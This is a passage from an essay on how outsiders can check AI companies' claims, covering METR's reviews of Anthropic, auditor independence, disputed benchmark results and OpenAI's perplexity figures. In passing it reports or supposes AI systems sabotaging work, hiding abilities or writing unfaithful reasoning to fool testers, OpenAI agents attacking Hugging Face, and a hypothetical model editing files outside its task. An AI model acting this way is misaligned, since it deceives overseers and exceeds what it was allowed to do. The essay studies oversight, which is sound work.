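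Even with this much access, nobody could observe how fast Anthropic would have advanced without AI. A randomised experiment within the company would help, but Anthropic would have to slow down some of its work to run one.

### The public version and the private one

The reviewers' conclusions were better supported when they compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic published a risk report and gave METR a fuller private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

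METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement that the acceleration was below 2 was therefore accurate on that measure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

No outsider could have found this from the public version. A reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. Comparing the two documents is also simpler than estimating acceleration, because METR only has to read both and report honestly what they contained.

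### What readers lost to the redactions

METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the key evidence. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

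In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", and that many of those conclusions matched his own. He described the redactions as a trade-off, arguing that helping competitors go faster would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the arguments. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

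His argument has some merit, because a list of the methods that doubled a company's rate of progress would be useful to every competitor. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking how METR weighed the evidence. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them, so another team might have read the same documents and arrived at 1.5.

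In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity before the report came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR explains why this is a serious loss. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust reviewers not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust the reviewers' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If reviewers publish their evidence, outsiders can form their own views and tell which reviewers are competent and which are too friendly to the company.

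She cites METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a case where this largely worked. METR left out its prompts and code, but she thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the events about as well as she can. The acceleration report falls well short of that standard, as METR acknowledges.

Cotra also wants companies to learn from each other's published evidence, which McCandlish fears they will do. Their positions conflict only partly, because she mainly wants companies to share how they manage the risk of losing control of AI, while he wants to hide what makes research faster. They conflict over evidence that bears on both, as many measures of research speed probably do.

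METR could reduce the need for trust without helping competitors by publishing each reviewer's own estimate of the acceleration. Readers could then see whether the estimates ranged from 1.8 to 2.2 or from 1.2 to 4. A second group could also read the private evidence and write down its estimate before seeing METR's. If the two groups agreed, readers would know that the result did not depend on one team's judgement. Comparing the two committees at NeurIPS similarly showed how much decisions depended on the choice of reviewers.

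### METR's earlier reviews

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, a narrower task in which reviewers start from the company's argument and check whether the evidence supports it.

In 2025 Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage the company's or its users' work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the argument with and without its redactions. They agreed that the risk was very low and considered the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text, and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

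METR's May 2026 review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report was more critical. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. The model already scored near the maximum on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

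METR obtained the questionnaire and found that the lowest probability option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have had a unanimous result even though nobody thought the risk was very low. The survey's title and opening also told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. METR thought this might have made them slightly more likely to give reassuring answers.

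Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that contacting only the people who gave more worrying answers can bias a result, although METR found no reason in the summaries it saw to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

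The reviewers also learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers and one missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and published two versions of its review, one of the original text and one that accounted for the expected changes.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of any credible report, after months of use, that the model had automated a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

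METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, which was probably right. The more useful finding in its review was that the survey would have given equally reassuring results for a considerably more capable model. METR graded each claim separately on the reasoning behind it, the clarity of the evidence and whether the reviewers agreed with it, so that readers wouldn't mistake agreement with the conclusion for approval of the evidence.

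### What reviewers still take on trust

Anthropic supplied nearly all the internal evidence for these reviews. After the 2025 review, the reviewers acknowledged that their procedure would not withstand a developer that tried to game it. A company could hand over accurate records but withhold inconvenient ones, and reviewers could not ask for records they didn't know existed.

Many outside testers also get much less access than METR had at Anthropic. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, it could run the model and read the reasoning the model wrote before answering, but could not inspect how OpenAI had trained it. METR therefore gave OpenAI an assurance checklist of facts about the model's development that METR's conclusions depended on. For example, the tests would be misleading if training had taught the model to hide its abilities or to write reasoning that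 did not reflect how it reached its answers.

METR generally could not verify the answers, but the checklist still made the evidence stronger. Without a checklist, a company can stay silent about an awkward fact and truthfully say that it answered every question. If it has to confirm in writing that it did not train the model in a particular way, it can hide that training only by lying, and a former employee or a later investigation could expose the lie. The checklist also shows readers which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

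Financial auditors deal with missing records by getting some of their evidence from people other than the company's managers. For example, they ask a bank directly how much money the company has. Wirecard, a German payments company, had auditors who instead accepted documents from a trustee for cash supposedly held in Singapore. According to the Financial Times, they did not ask the bank itself for crucial account information for more than three years. In 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist.

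Someone reviewing an AI developer could make a similar check on computing power. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, gives a reviewer the records of 40 training runs that used a total of 70 million hours of processor time. The reviewer then asks the company that rents Halden its processors how many hours it billed for, and the answer is 100 million. The reviewer now knows that Halden has 30 million hours left to explain, though not what they were used for. They may have gone to serving customers, or to a model that Halden never mentioned.

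### Who controls publication?

An embarrassing finding is useful to the public only if the company cannot suppress it. METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before it could publish its work on GPT-5. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the review of its February report, and to redact sensitive information. It used neither right, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers would at least have noticed if no review had appeared.

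METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers how AI agents might act against the companies that use them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see private evidence. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR also wrote each company a private report, and the companies decided which of their non-public evidence could appear in the public report but had no editorial control over it.

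These terms became more important in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer over a long period with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. At the end of the month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls and work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

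No court can enforce the accord. A promise to have an auditor also does not specify what the auditor may see and publish, so the companies and evaluators had to negotiate this privately. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. A follow-up, published by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, quotes a person familiar with the talks as saying Anthropic had since become more open.

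Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but METR can dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

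METR's terms with Anthropic improved over the year.

| | Can Anthropic block publication? | What can it redact? | What can METR say about redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the February risk report (May 2026) | Yes, though it did not | Sensitive information; it removed nothing | Whether Anthropic made any |
| Assessment of research speed (November 2026) | METR published its main conclusions freely | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them |
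| Embedded team (from October 2026) | Not findings on risks, incidents or practices | Narrowly defined material | It can publicly dispute them |

The November report came out after Anthropic had announced the new terms, but the work began earlier and was separate from the embedded team's, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms work in practice. The terms will be tested when METR's embedded team wants to publish evidence that Anthropic would prefer to withhold. The result will depend largely on how strictly the two sides interpret "narrowly defined".

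Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than it gives METR, which is in the highest of three access tiers the company is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out limited investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, but they must accept redactions, which they can publicly challenge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

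If an evaluator needs approval to publish, readers should be careful about how they interpret its silence. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews and approves only the six favourable ones. Outsiders see six reviews and no criticism, just as doctors once saw almost nothing but successful trials of antidepressants. The company could adopt the remedy used in medicine and announce each review when it begins, with its subject and an expected date, so that a missing report would be obvious.

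The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed its own conditions for such work. It said developers should let evaluators interview staff in private and publish promptly, and evaluators should disclose any redactions and limits on their access. Privacy matters because employees may be reluctant to contradict the company in front of a manager. A finding about a model also loses much of its value if evaluators publish it after the company has replaced the model.

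### How much access does an audit need?

"Independent review" can describe anything from a week of testing to a permanent team, so *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how thorough a review was. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At higher levels, they see more of the company, stay longer and rely less on its claims. At the highest, they check continuously and could detect active deception by the company.

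Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a general baseline for developers of the most advanced models, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The highest level would need methods that nobody has fully developed. For example, auditors would have to establish that a company had no secret models, which is much harder than examining the models it shows them.

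METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic went deeper than most tests of AI models, but the company still supplied the records. An embedded team can spend months following up a discrepancy and may come across documents nobody thought to hand over, so it is harder for a company to leave things out. But employees can still move a sensitive conversation to a channel the evaluators cannot see.

The rarer a problem is, the more records an auditor must read to detect it. Suppose Halden tells customers that Rook never edits files outside its assigned task, and an auditor samples Rook's sessions to check. If Rook makes such edits in one session out of 100, the auditor must read about 300 random sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At one session in 1,000, the auditor must read about 3,000, and at one in 100,000, about 300,000. An auditor with fifteen interviews and a few hundred logs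 can establish how a company usually works, but not that something rare never happens.

The auditor, not Halden, has to choose which sessions to read. Access to the whole collection is therefore worth more than a large sample that Halden has prepared, even if the auditor reads only a small part of the collection.

Checking a capability score usually requires less access. An auditor who wants to confirm that Rook repaired 180 of 200 programs needs access to the model, the harness, the programs and enough computing power to repeat the run. With the logs of earlier runs, the auditor could also check whether Halden had reported only its best attempt. None of this requires Rook's weights or the details of its training, which are probably what Halden most wants to protect. But an auditor who asks why Rook improved may be asking for the trade secret itself. Anthropic's heaviest redactions concerned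 a question of this kind.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer?

A company that selects its own reviewer can choose a lenient one, and a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. In Reuters' reporting, experts raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose their own reviewers. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

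METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, which removes much of the financial pressure. For the acceleration assessment, Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. But METR also depends on companies for access, and a company could withdraw it after a harsh report. METR's criticisms in May and November suggest that this risk has not stopped it from speaking out, but they don't show what it would do if a finding threatened a company's share sale.

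Other evaluators have closer business ties to the developer. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to sell Claude-based services to other businesses. Accenture earns more if customers trust Claude, so a favourable report from Faculty is weaker evidence than an identical one from a firm with no such interest.

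Financial auditing has had the same conflict for much longer. Companies pay their own auditors, and many also used to buy consulting from them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed in 2001, a US law banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. The law also made a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, responsible for hiring and overseeing the auditor, and it created a public body, the PCAOB, to inspect auditors' work. A listed company that changes its auditor must also disclose the change and whether it had disagreed with the previous auditor.

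The company still pays its auditor, and the rules have not made every audit reliable. In 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, the PCAOB's inspectors judged that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. But investors at least have a regulator that reads the auditors' files, while nobody inspects the work of AI evaluators in this way.

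*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested what happens when a company neither chooses its auditor nor pays it directly. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers left some plants under this system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of the measurements as a check. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

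The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the random assignment contributed compared with the fixed fee or the repeated measurements. Pollution is also easier to measure than the effect of AI on research, because a second team can repeat a reading at the same chimney but can't rerun a year of work at Anthropic. Even so, the size of the difference suggests that an auditor's incentives deserve as much attention as its expertise.

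AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could use it to assign evaluators. At present, there are too few candidates. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign at random, but few organisations could carry out a review like METR's, and AI companies employ many of the people with the right skills. Until there are more evaluators, a company could still choose its own reviewer but appoint it for a fixed term of several years. If the company ended the arrangement early, it would explain why publicly, as a listed company does when it changes its auditor.

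Financial auditors also have settled accounting standards, so they can confirm that a company's revenue doubled, but there is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI research. METR had to choose the index, the starting date and the models to include before it could say that progress at Anthropic had doubled, and different choices gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, and that outside investigators should therefore concentrate on producing new evidence instead of checking what companies say.

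## How have unreviewed claims held up once outsiders could test them?

Outsiders usually can't test a claim until the developer releases the model, publishes the output or describes the test more fully. They can now test several well-known claims.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. It did strikingly well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns one into the other, then applies it to a new grid. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* lists earlier scores of 5% for GPT-4o and 21% for o1-preview. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested o3 on puzzles it keeps mostly private. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

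OpenAI did not disclose the cost of the larger run. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the smaller run cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. If cost rises in proportion to computing power, the larger run, which made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, would have cost about $1.1 million, or $2,900 per puzzle. ARC Prize later raised its own cost estimate about tenfold.

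The o3 model available to customers in April 2025 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different model from the one tested in December. The April model ran with less computing power, and OpenAI said it had trained only the earlier model on the benchmark's public puzzles. The December scores were accurate, but customers could not buy the model that was tested.

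OpenAI also announced a result on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI's o3*, OpenAI claimed a score of 25%, up from 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI did not disclose until the day of the announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open.

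When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, roughly 15 points below OpenAI's headline result from December. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large on a test with well over a hundred problems. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better harness, and noted that the two tests used different versions of the problem set. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score close to 10%, which most headlines left out. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but the undisclosed funding gave readers a reason to wonder whether it had.

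### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold.

OpenAI asked three former Olympiad medallists to mark its model's proofs, while Google DeepMind submitted its model's proofs to the competition's official coordinators, who used the same marking scheme as for the students. The official marking is stronger evidence because Google did not choose the markers. But both companies published the proofs, so any mathematician could mark them again, and neither score has been overturned.

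Neither route tested the conditions under which the results were produced. The organisers said they could not check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. As with o3, the public also got a different system from the one that produced the result. In August Google released a faster version of its model, which it rated at bronze-medal standard.

### Two claims about Erdős problems

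In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website tracking Erdős's problems, replied that the claim was a serious misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions.

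Weil deleted the post within days. The model had found correct solutions in old literature, which is useful, but it had not solved the problems itself. Bloom could correct the error quickly because he knew what "open" meant on his own website and could look up the papers.

OpenAI's next major Erdős claim held up much better. The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. For four points the maximum is five, which you get from two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that for large n this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture by showing that some arrangements have more than n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

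This time OpenAI had outside mathematicians, including Bloom, check the proof before the announcement. They also published their own explanation of the argument. Readers still had to rely on OpenAI's account of how the model had found the proof.

### Two disputes from September 2026

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark in which a model has to explore unfamiliar interactive environments and work out what to do. The same model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which it uses for every developer's model, and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

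Someone comparing Astra with a competitor needs the 62.7% score. A customer who would use Astra with OpenAI's features may learn more from the 99.9% score, but only about tasks like these. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only of the higher score. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, whereas with o3 readers had to wait four months to discover the difference.

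Later that month Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. "Helped" could mean that Claude had the decisive idea or that it tidied up somebody else's. Outsiders could learn from a full log of the group's exchanges with Claude what the group had told the model before it made its suggestions, but not what Anthropic's own scientists contributed.

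### Which part failed most often?

| Claim | What the developer withheld | Who checked | Outcome | Weak part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 scores 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | Model, cost | ARC Prize | Score confirmed; released o3 scored 41% to 53% | Conditions |
| o3 scores 25% on FrontierMath | Model, full test settings | Epoch AI | Released o3 scored about 10% | Conditions |
| OpenAI model reaches Olympiad gold standard | Model, computing power | Three former medallists | Score stands | None found; conditions unchecked |
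| Google DeepMind model does the same | Model, computing power | Official coordinators | Score stands | None found; conditions unchecked |
| GPT-5 solves ten open Erdős problems | Source of the solutions | Thomas Bloom | OpenAI's vice-president deleted the claim | Attribution |
| OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture | Model | Outside mathematicians | They accepted the proof | None found; conditions unchecked |
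| GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Model weights | ARC Prize | 62.7% in the standard harness | Conditions |
| Claude helps to discover an enzyme system | Not clear | Copenhagen group disputes the credit | Unresolved | Attribution |

Conditions caused the problem in three of the eight cases, and outsiders could not check the conditions in three more. Attribution was wrong in one case and is disputed in another. Nobody showed that the score or the output itself was wrong in any of the eight. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof fits this pattern, since mathematicians argue more about whose ideas it used than about whether it is valid. Llama 4 also fits, because the doubt concerns the private variants Meta tested. The claims about Mythos fit less well, because reviewers confirmed most of the flaws but considered fewer of them serious.

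Developers have good reason to make sure their results are correct, because outsiders can check correctness most easily and a false proof would be embarrassing. Leaving out the number of attempts is less risky, since the published score is still true. The table has no entries on generality, but this is weak evidence that the headlines were justified. For example, nobody tested the December 2024 version of o3 on a wide range of ordinary work, and by the time its successor was on sale, there was much less interest in doing so.

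The table contains well-known cases, not a random sample, so it can't show how often AI companies make misleading claims. Suppose companies make 200 claims, of which 20 are misleading, and the press examines half of the misleading ones but only 5% of the others. A list based on press reports would contain 10 misleading claims and 9 sound ones, so more than half would be misleading, although the true rate was 10%. The table also leaves out every claim that nobody has been able to test, and those could be better or worse than the rest.

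### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Most outsiders still cannot check one important set of figures. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a measure called log-perplexity for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Sam Altman backed the proposal. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki did not suggest a first limit or a date.

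Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. OpenAI's figures are for base models, which have completed pre-training, the long first stage of learning to predict text, but not the later training that turns them into products. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The result is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50% and 1.61 if it was 20%. The tester repeats this for every token in the test data and averages the results, so three tokens with those probabilities would give a log-perplexity of 0.80. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a 100% chance would score zero.

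GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. These small differences are easier to interpret as probabilities. The average probability (geometric mean) that each model gave the correct token was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

According to Hindustan Times, the test data is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they have neither the code nor the base models. They also don't know who wrote the code. If OpenAI's models wrote part of it, newer models trained on similar output might predict it better for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

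Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses:

- Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Predicting tokens is not a task that anyone cares about for its own sake.
- The score leaves out progress after pre-training, including the step-by-step reasoning that greatly improved recent models.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of the code is inherently unpredictable.

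An improvement is hard to judge when the lowest possible score is unknown. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but only a fifth if it is 0.30.

The score can fail to reflect large gains in capability. Zvi points out that on OpenAI's own chart, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, although GPT-5.2 was much more capable. He concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and reasoning. The similar scores also make it less likely that OpenAI invented the figures to impress people, since invented figures would probably show steadier improvement.

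The steep improvement in 2026 has attracted more suspicion. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI progress, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, because recent models train on more code and the test consists of code. Zvi doubts this but considers it possible. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

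A new tokenizer can change the per-token score without changing the model's ability. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens, and a model averages 0.80 per token, for a total of 800. If another tokenizer splits the file into 800 tokens and the total is still 800, the average rises to 1.00. Dividing the total by the number of bytes avoids the problem, because the byte count doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

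In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested Ord's concern on models that anyone can download. He measured the base versions of 19 reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other data, all newer than the models' training data. The scores on the three kinds of data rose and fell together, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. This makes it less likely that testing on code gives misleading results, but he could not run OpenAI's models or use its test data.

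Ivanov also estimated that models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%) would therefore have continued under a limit on perplexity. He is unsure whether this applies to the leading private models. A developer under such a limit would also have more reason to look for improvements elsewhere, or to make its perplexity look worse. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, however capable it was.

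A better perplexity score doesn't always mean that a model is right more often, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this mathematically for the type of network behind most language models. For example, suppose one model gives the correct token a 51% chance every time. Its first choice is always right, and its log-perplexity is 0.67. A second model gives the correct token a 99% chance nine times out of ten and a 1% chance the tenth time. Its first choice is wrong a tenth of the time, but it scores better, with a log-perplexity of 0.47 (lower is better).

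Microsoft has come closest to an outside check so far. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said the company's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the data, and Suleyman said the scores were directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. According to Zvi, Suleyman also suggested that developers report the score per byte in future and agree on other test data, since most of them can't use OpenAI's.

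Microsoft's result shows that another company can run the test and get a plausible score. It doesn't confirm any of OpenAI's figures, because Microsoft measured its own model. Microsoft is also not a neutral party. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, is its main cloud partner and has a licence to its technology until 2032.

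OpenAI could make its figures easier to check without releasing the code. It could publish scores for several downloadable models on the same snapshot, and outsiders could then see whether those models rank in the same order on public data. An evaluator with access to OpenAI could also recalculate the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which would show whether the tokenizer change affected the curve.

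Pachocki's wider argument, that new abilities appear as perplexity falls, is harder to test. Zvi objects that nearly everything about AI models improves over time, so lower perplexity and new abilities can appear together without one causing the other. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be, so almost any impressive result from such a model could count as confirming his prediction.

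### Leaks and employees' statements

Leaks sometimes reveal a capability before its developer does. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the researchers' letter, and a source told The Verge that the board had never received one. Later reports linked the project to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, so the leak was apparently right that OpenAI had made progress on mathematical reasoning. But it included no score or description of a test, so readers could not tell how capable the system was.

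A leak is much stronger evidence if it contains something outsiders can test. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers. Somebody posted them online about a week later, and anyone with suitable hardware could then check Meta's scores.

How much weight an employee's statement deserves depends on how the person knows and what they stand to gain. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He gave his name and made a specific accusation that former colleagues could deny. However, he had led a separate research group, so he may have known about the tests only at second hand. He was also starting his own AI company, which gave him some interest in criticising Meta's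 approach.

Employees' statements that favour their employer deserve less weight, even when they are sincere. Pachocki says it felt "deeply surreal" to watch the model's solutions to old mathematical questions appear one after another in a Slack thread. This shows that OpenAI's staff were impressed, but the published proofs are much better evidence of what the model can do.

Several people may also be repeating the same source. If five Halden employees tell reporters that Rook can do a senior engineer's job, and all five heard it in the same presentation, they provide little more evidence than one of them would. A reporter could ask what each had personally seen Rook do. Guesses by well-informed outsiders are even weaker evidence. Zvi quotes Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, as strongly suspecting that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contains perplexity figures, but Calvin says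 he has no private information.

Employees' silence is weak evidence that a claim is accurate. Staff often own shares in the company and have signed confidentiality agreements, and only a few may know how a particular test was run. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it would do little to protect an engineer who revealed that a reported mathematics score took a thousand attempts.

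## How much should an outsider believe a particular claim?

Some of these claims took months to settle, but investors, customers and governments often have to act sooner. They can still estimate how likely a claim is to be true by asking how plausible it was before the announcement and how much the announcement should change their minds.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose Halden, the invented developer, has been trying to build a model that repairs at least 80% of a certain kind of software fault on the first try. Before any announcement, an outsider gives Halden a 30% chance of having succeeded. This starting estimate is called the prior.

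Halden then announces success. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that announcement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The outsider thinks Halden would announce success 60% of the time if it had succeeded. If it had not, it might still do so 20% of the time, because of a faulty test, a generous definition or exaggeration. The ratio is 60 / 20, or 3.

An example with 100 developers in the same position shows the effect. Thirty have succeeded, and 18 of them announce it. Of the other 70, 14 falsely announce success. Eighteen of the 32 announcements are therefore true, so the outsider should now consider the claim 56% likely to be true.

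An independent tester then checks the claim on new programs. If the tester would pass 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9. About 16.2 of the 18 true announcements would pass, along with 1.4 of the 14 false ones, so a pass raises the probability that the claim is true to 92%. A fail would have lowered it to 12.5%.

A shorter way to do the same calculation uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

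new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 30% is odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 3 and then by 9 gives about 11.6, and 11.6 / 12.6 is 92%.

The economist Milgrom (1981) uses this rule in *Good News and Bad News* to define neutral news as news that is equally probable whatever the truth is. Its ratio is 1, so it should not change anyone's mind. If Halden would call Rook "a major step forward" whether or not the model worked, a reader can ignore the phrase. The same applies to a confident tone or an impressive demonstration that Halden could have staged with an older model.

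The share of false claims that a check passes limits how much a pass should raise an outsider's confidence. If a tester passes 10% of false claims, the ratio of the pass rate for true claims to the pass rate for false ones is at most 10, even if every true claim passes. For a consultant who would pass 60% of false claims, the ratio is at most about 1.7.

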